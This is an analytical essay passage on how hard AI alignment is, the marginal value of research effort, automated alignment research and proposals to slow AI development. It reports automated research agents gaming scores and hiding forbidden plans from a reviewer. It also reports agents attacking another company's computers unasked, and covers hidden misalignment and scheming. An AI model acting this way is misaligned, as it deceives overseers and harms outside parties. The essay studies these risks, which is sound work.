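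If effort adds to the log-odds of success, a small amount of it raises a 1% chance only about a twenty-fifth as much as it raises a 50% chance. In 2022 Yudkowsky, who thought humanity's chance of survival was near zero, proposed that people should work to add log-odds of survival anyway. Someone who is less sure of the odds has a stronger reason to work. Suppose she gives 80% credence to a hard world, in which the chance of success is 1%, and 20% to an easier one, in which it is 50%. Her overall chance of success is 10.8%. One more unit of log-odds in both worlds raises it to 16.8%, and more than three quarters of the gain comes from the easier world. She should therefore favour work that would help in the easier world.

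The logistic and log-uniform models differ mainly at the extremes. Cotton-Barratt expected a careful person's credence about *D* to form a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, and approximated it with the log-uniform distribution. In the middle of the hump, both models give roughly equal gains for each doubling. The approximation fails in the tails, and Yudkowsky places humanity in one of them.

### How hard researchers think alignment is

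Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to kill everyone, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. He adds that methods that work on weak systems may stop working on dangerous ones. On this view, extra effort helps little unless it prepares people for a situation they can't rehearse. Nate Soares, lead author of *Corrigibility*, calls the technical problem a normal one and blames the circumstances in which people have to solve it, so he might agree with an optimist about the mathematics and still expect failure. Governments could change one of those circumstances, haste, but the lack of a second chance is harder to change.

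Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a widely shared chart of opinions about how hard alignment is, on a scale with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP and impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an online essay, gives rough figures for the labels in years of full-time work by one person. The figures come from AI systems asked to research them.

| Project | Person-years | Period |
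|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years |

P versus NP is at the top of Olah's scale, though mathematicians have put less work into it than engineers put into steam safety. The top of the scale therefore marks problems that may need a new idea, not those that have taken the most labour, and governments can't reliably buy new ideas. The essay places alignment between steam engines and Apollo, and includes a guess that 10–20% of the work is done. The figures for alignment are especially uncertain, since different AI systems gave ranges that hardly overlapped.

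Suppose 10,000 person-years have gone into alignment without solving it, and the total needed is log-uniformly distributed between that and Apollo's 3.5 million. Doubling the work would then have about a 12% chance of success. The chance falls to about 9% for someone who also gives 25% credence to alignment being a problem like P versus NP, which extra labour would do little to solve.

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo. He considers most current language models fairly well aligned, and thinks that if the job were only to train away misbehaviour that people can easily detect, it would be at the steam-engine level. He expects the hard parts to come later, for three reasons:

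- *Oversight.* People can still read what models do and judge it. They will have no reliable way to check the work of a system much smarter than they are.
- *Hidden misalignment.* Misaligned models have so far given themselves away, for example by writing down their bad reasoning. More capable models might hide it better.
- *Long tasks.* Developers have done little training on tasks that reward pursuing a goal in the world over a long period, such as running a company. He thinks such training could produce schemers.

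At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger gave a 20–25% chance that training on long tasks would cause a catastrophic problem, 10–15% that reinforcement learning would do so by bringing out misaligned personas, and 5–10% that pretraining alone would. He has since lowered the figure for pretraining to 1–5%, because larger pretrained models have continued to predict text without acting as agents. The estimated difficulty fell because a fixed fact about a training method became better known, without anyone solving a problem. The facts about training on long tasks are just as fixed, but Hubinger thinks developers have barely begun to gather evidence about them.

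Transformer reports that Leike also thinks researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. David Dalrymple, who finds current models more aligned than he expected, still puts the low end of his range for existential risk from AI at 5%.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens's reply to Hubinger, argues that humanity might fail to solve even a problem of that difficulty. Steam pumps had worked for decades when Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, but pumps don't need brakes, and he built the vehicle without them. By some accounts it hit a wall. Inventors could learn from such accidents, but people might not survive a similar oversight in a superintelligent system. Even if alignment is easy and methods for weak systems carry over to strong ones, Dickens gives a 10% chance that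 misaligned AI causes extinction, because developers may be careless. Arguably, though, Olah's steam-engine category already assumes that developers can test and repair as they go. If so, much of the disagreement is about whether the number of attempts belongs in the definition of difficulty.

Sammy Martin's 2023 scale ranks possible worlds on ten levels by which methods would be enough to align AI in them. At level 1, ordinary training produces no serious danger. At level 2, RLHF is enough, and at level 10 nothing works. Because the scale defines difficulty by techniques instead of hours of work, an experiment that shows a technique failing rules out the levels at which it should have worked. A success with a weak model gives less evidence about more capable ones.

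Optimists such as Belrose and Pope, who expect training to teach networks roughly what the data encourage, think the fixed facts are more favourable. In 2023 Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%. If they are right, ordinary diligence would secure most of the benefit, and a huge research programme would add little. Extreme pessimists also expect low returns from extra effort, but for the opposite reason. People who place humanity near the middle of the curve expect the highest returns.

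### Research by AI systems

AI systems can now supply some of the effort. An earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), had Claude look for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. For each kind:

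1. Four AI agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip.
3. Another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged its general abilities. The agents saw the scores and tried again.
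5. The researchers measured the best methods on a test that the agents had never seen.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour a method closed. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of that gap. They also beat the untrained model on all ten unseen tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

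Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven problems the people tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. Human proposals against deception closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the agents, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. The comparison also favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people submitted an idea and never saw its score. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for researchers. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference to their results.

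The safety methods probably made the models less capable. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the ability check because its samples were too small to confirm a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72%. The 65% may be too high, because Sonnet was working to improve results on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement survives further reinforcement learning.

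The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise forbidden plans from the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to evade detection, and that a system that pursued high scores more strongly could tamper with the tests.

They also point out that agents can't improve a score when no test exists, and that some failures may appear only over days of work, which makes each experiment slow. The study shows that work on measurable misbehaviour now takes few resources, but Hubinger considers measurable misbehaviour the easy part. He supports automating alignment research but expects it to need a lot of human work on the hard problems. Developers would also have to align the automated researchers and know the problems well enough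 to judge their answers.

The human share of the work limits how much automation can help. If people must do a tenth of it, such as checking results, and AI systems do the rest a hundred times faster, the whole job goes about nine times faster. In the log-uniform model with four orders of magnitude, a hundredfold increase in effort would add 50 percentage points to the chance of success, while a ninefold increase would add 24. If nobody knows how to do the checking, the gain could be close to nothing.

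### Buying time

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing down AI development so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the essay in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked computers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't deceive people well or act coherently, and studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. On this view, an hour of alignment research achieves more once the systems worth studying exist.

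How much difference two years can make depends on how near a solution is. In the log-uniform model with four orders of magnitude, raising the chance of success by 30 percentage points requires total work to grow to about 16 times what has been done so far. If people were confident that the answer lay within one order of magnitude, doubling the total would be enough. Two years can therefore make a great difference if the remaining problem is small, or if better models and automated research make those years far more productive than earlier ones.

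In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster" and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. That is consistent with a fixed difficulty only if the threshold for success is within reach.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that a year or two of slowdown could make the risk very small. He expects that to take many years, and probably an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Using his forecasting model, Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty.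 Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the wait continued throughout that period. By these estimates, the proposed measures would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

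### What an early answer is worth

Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how hard the problem is, so it is worth something to find out early. Suppose a government thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard and must choose between carrying on and a two-year slowdown. It considers the slowdown as bad in itself as 16 points of risk, because of delayed medicines and other losses. The total losses, in points of risk, are:

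| | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 4 | 50 | 27 |
| Slow down | 4 + 16 = 20 | 14 + 16 = 30 | 25 |

Without more information, the government should slow down, for an average loss of 25. If it could first learn whether alignment is easy or hard, it would carry on in the easy case and slow down in the hard one, for an average loss of (4 + 30)/2 = 17. The information is therefore worth 8 points.

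The information is worth less the later it arrives. If it arrives halfway through the slowdown, the government can save only the second year in the easy case. The losses are then 12 and 30, which average 21, and the information is worth 4 points. At the end of the two years, it is worth nothing for this decision.

An imperfect test can still be useful. Suppose a test gives the result "hard" in 80% of hard cases and 10% of easy ones. Acting on it gives an average loss of about 19.8, so the test is worth about 5 points. But if Hubinger is right that the hard parts haven't appeared yet, tests on today's models could give the result "easy" in both cases, and such a test is worth nothing however often researchers repeat it. An informative test has to reproduce the hard parts early. Hubinger therefore wants researchers to study long-horizon training by deliberately building small models that go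 wrong in known ways.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that clear evidence that alignment is about as hard as the Apollo program, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's terms, would justify far more money for safety research. Clear evidence that it is like P versus NP, or impossible, would in the essay's view make an enforced pause the only rational course.
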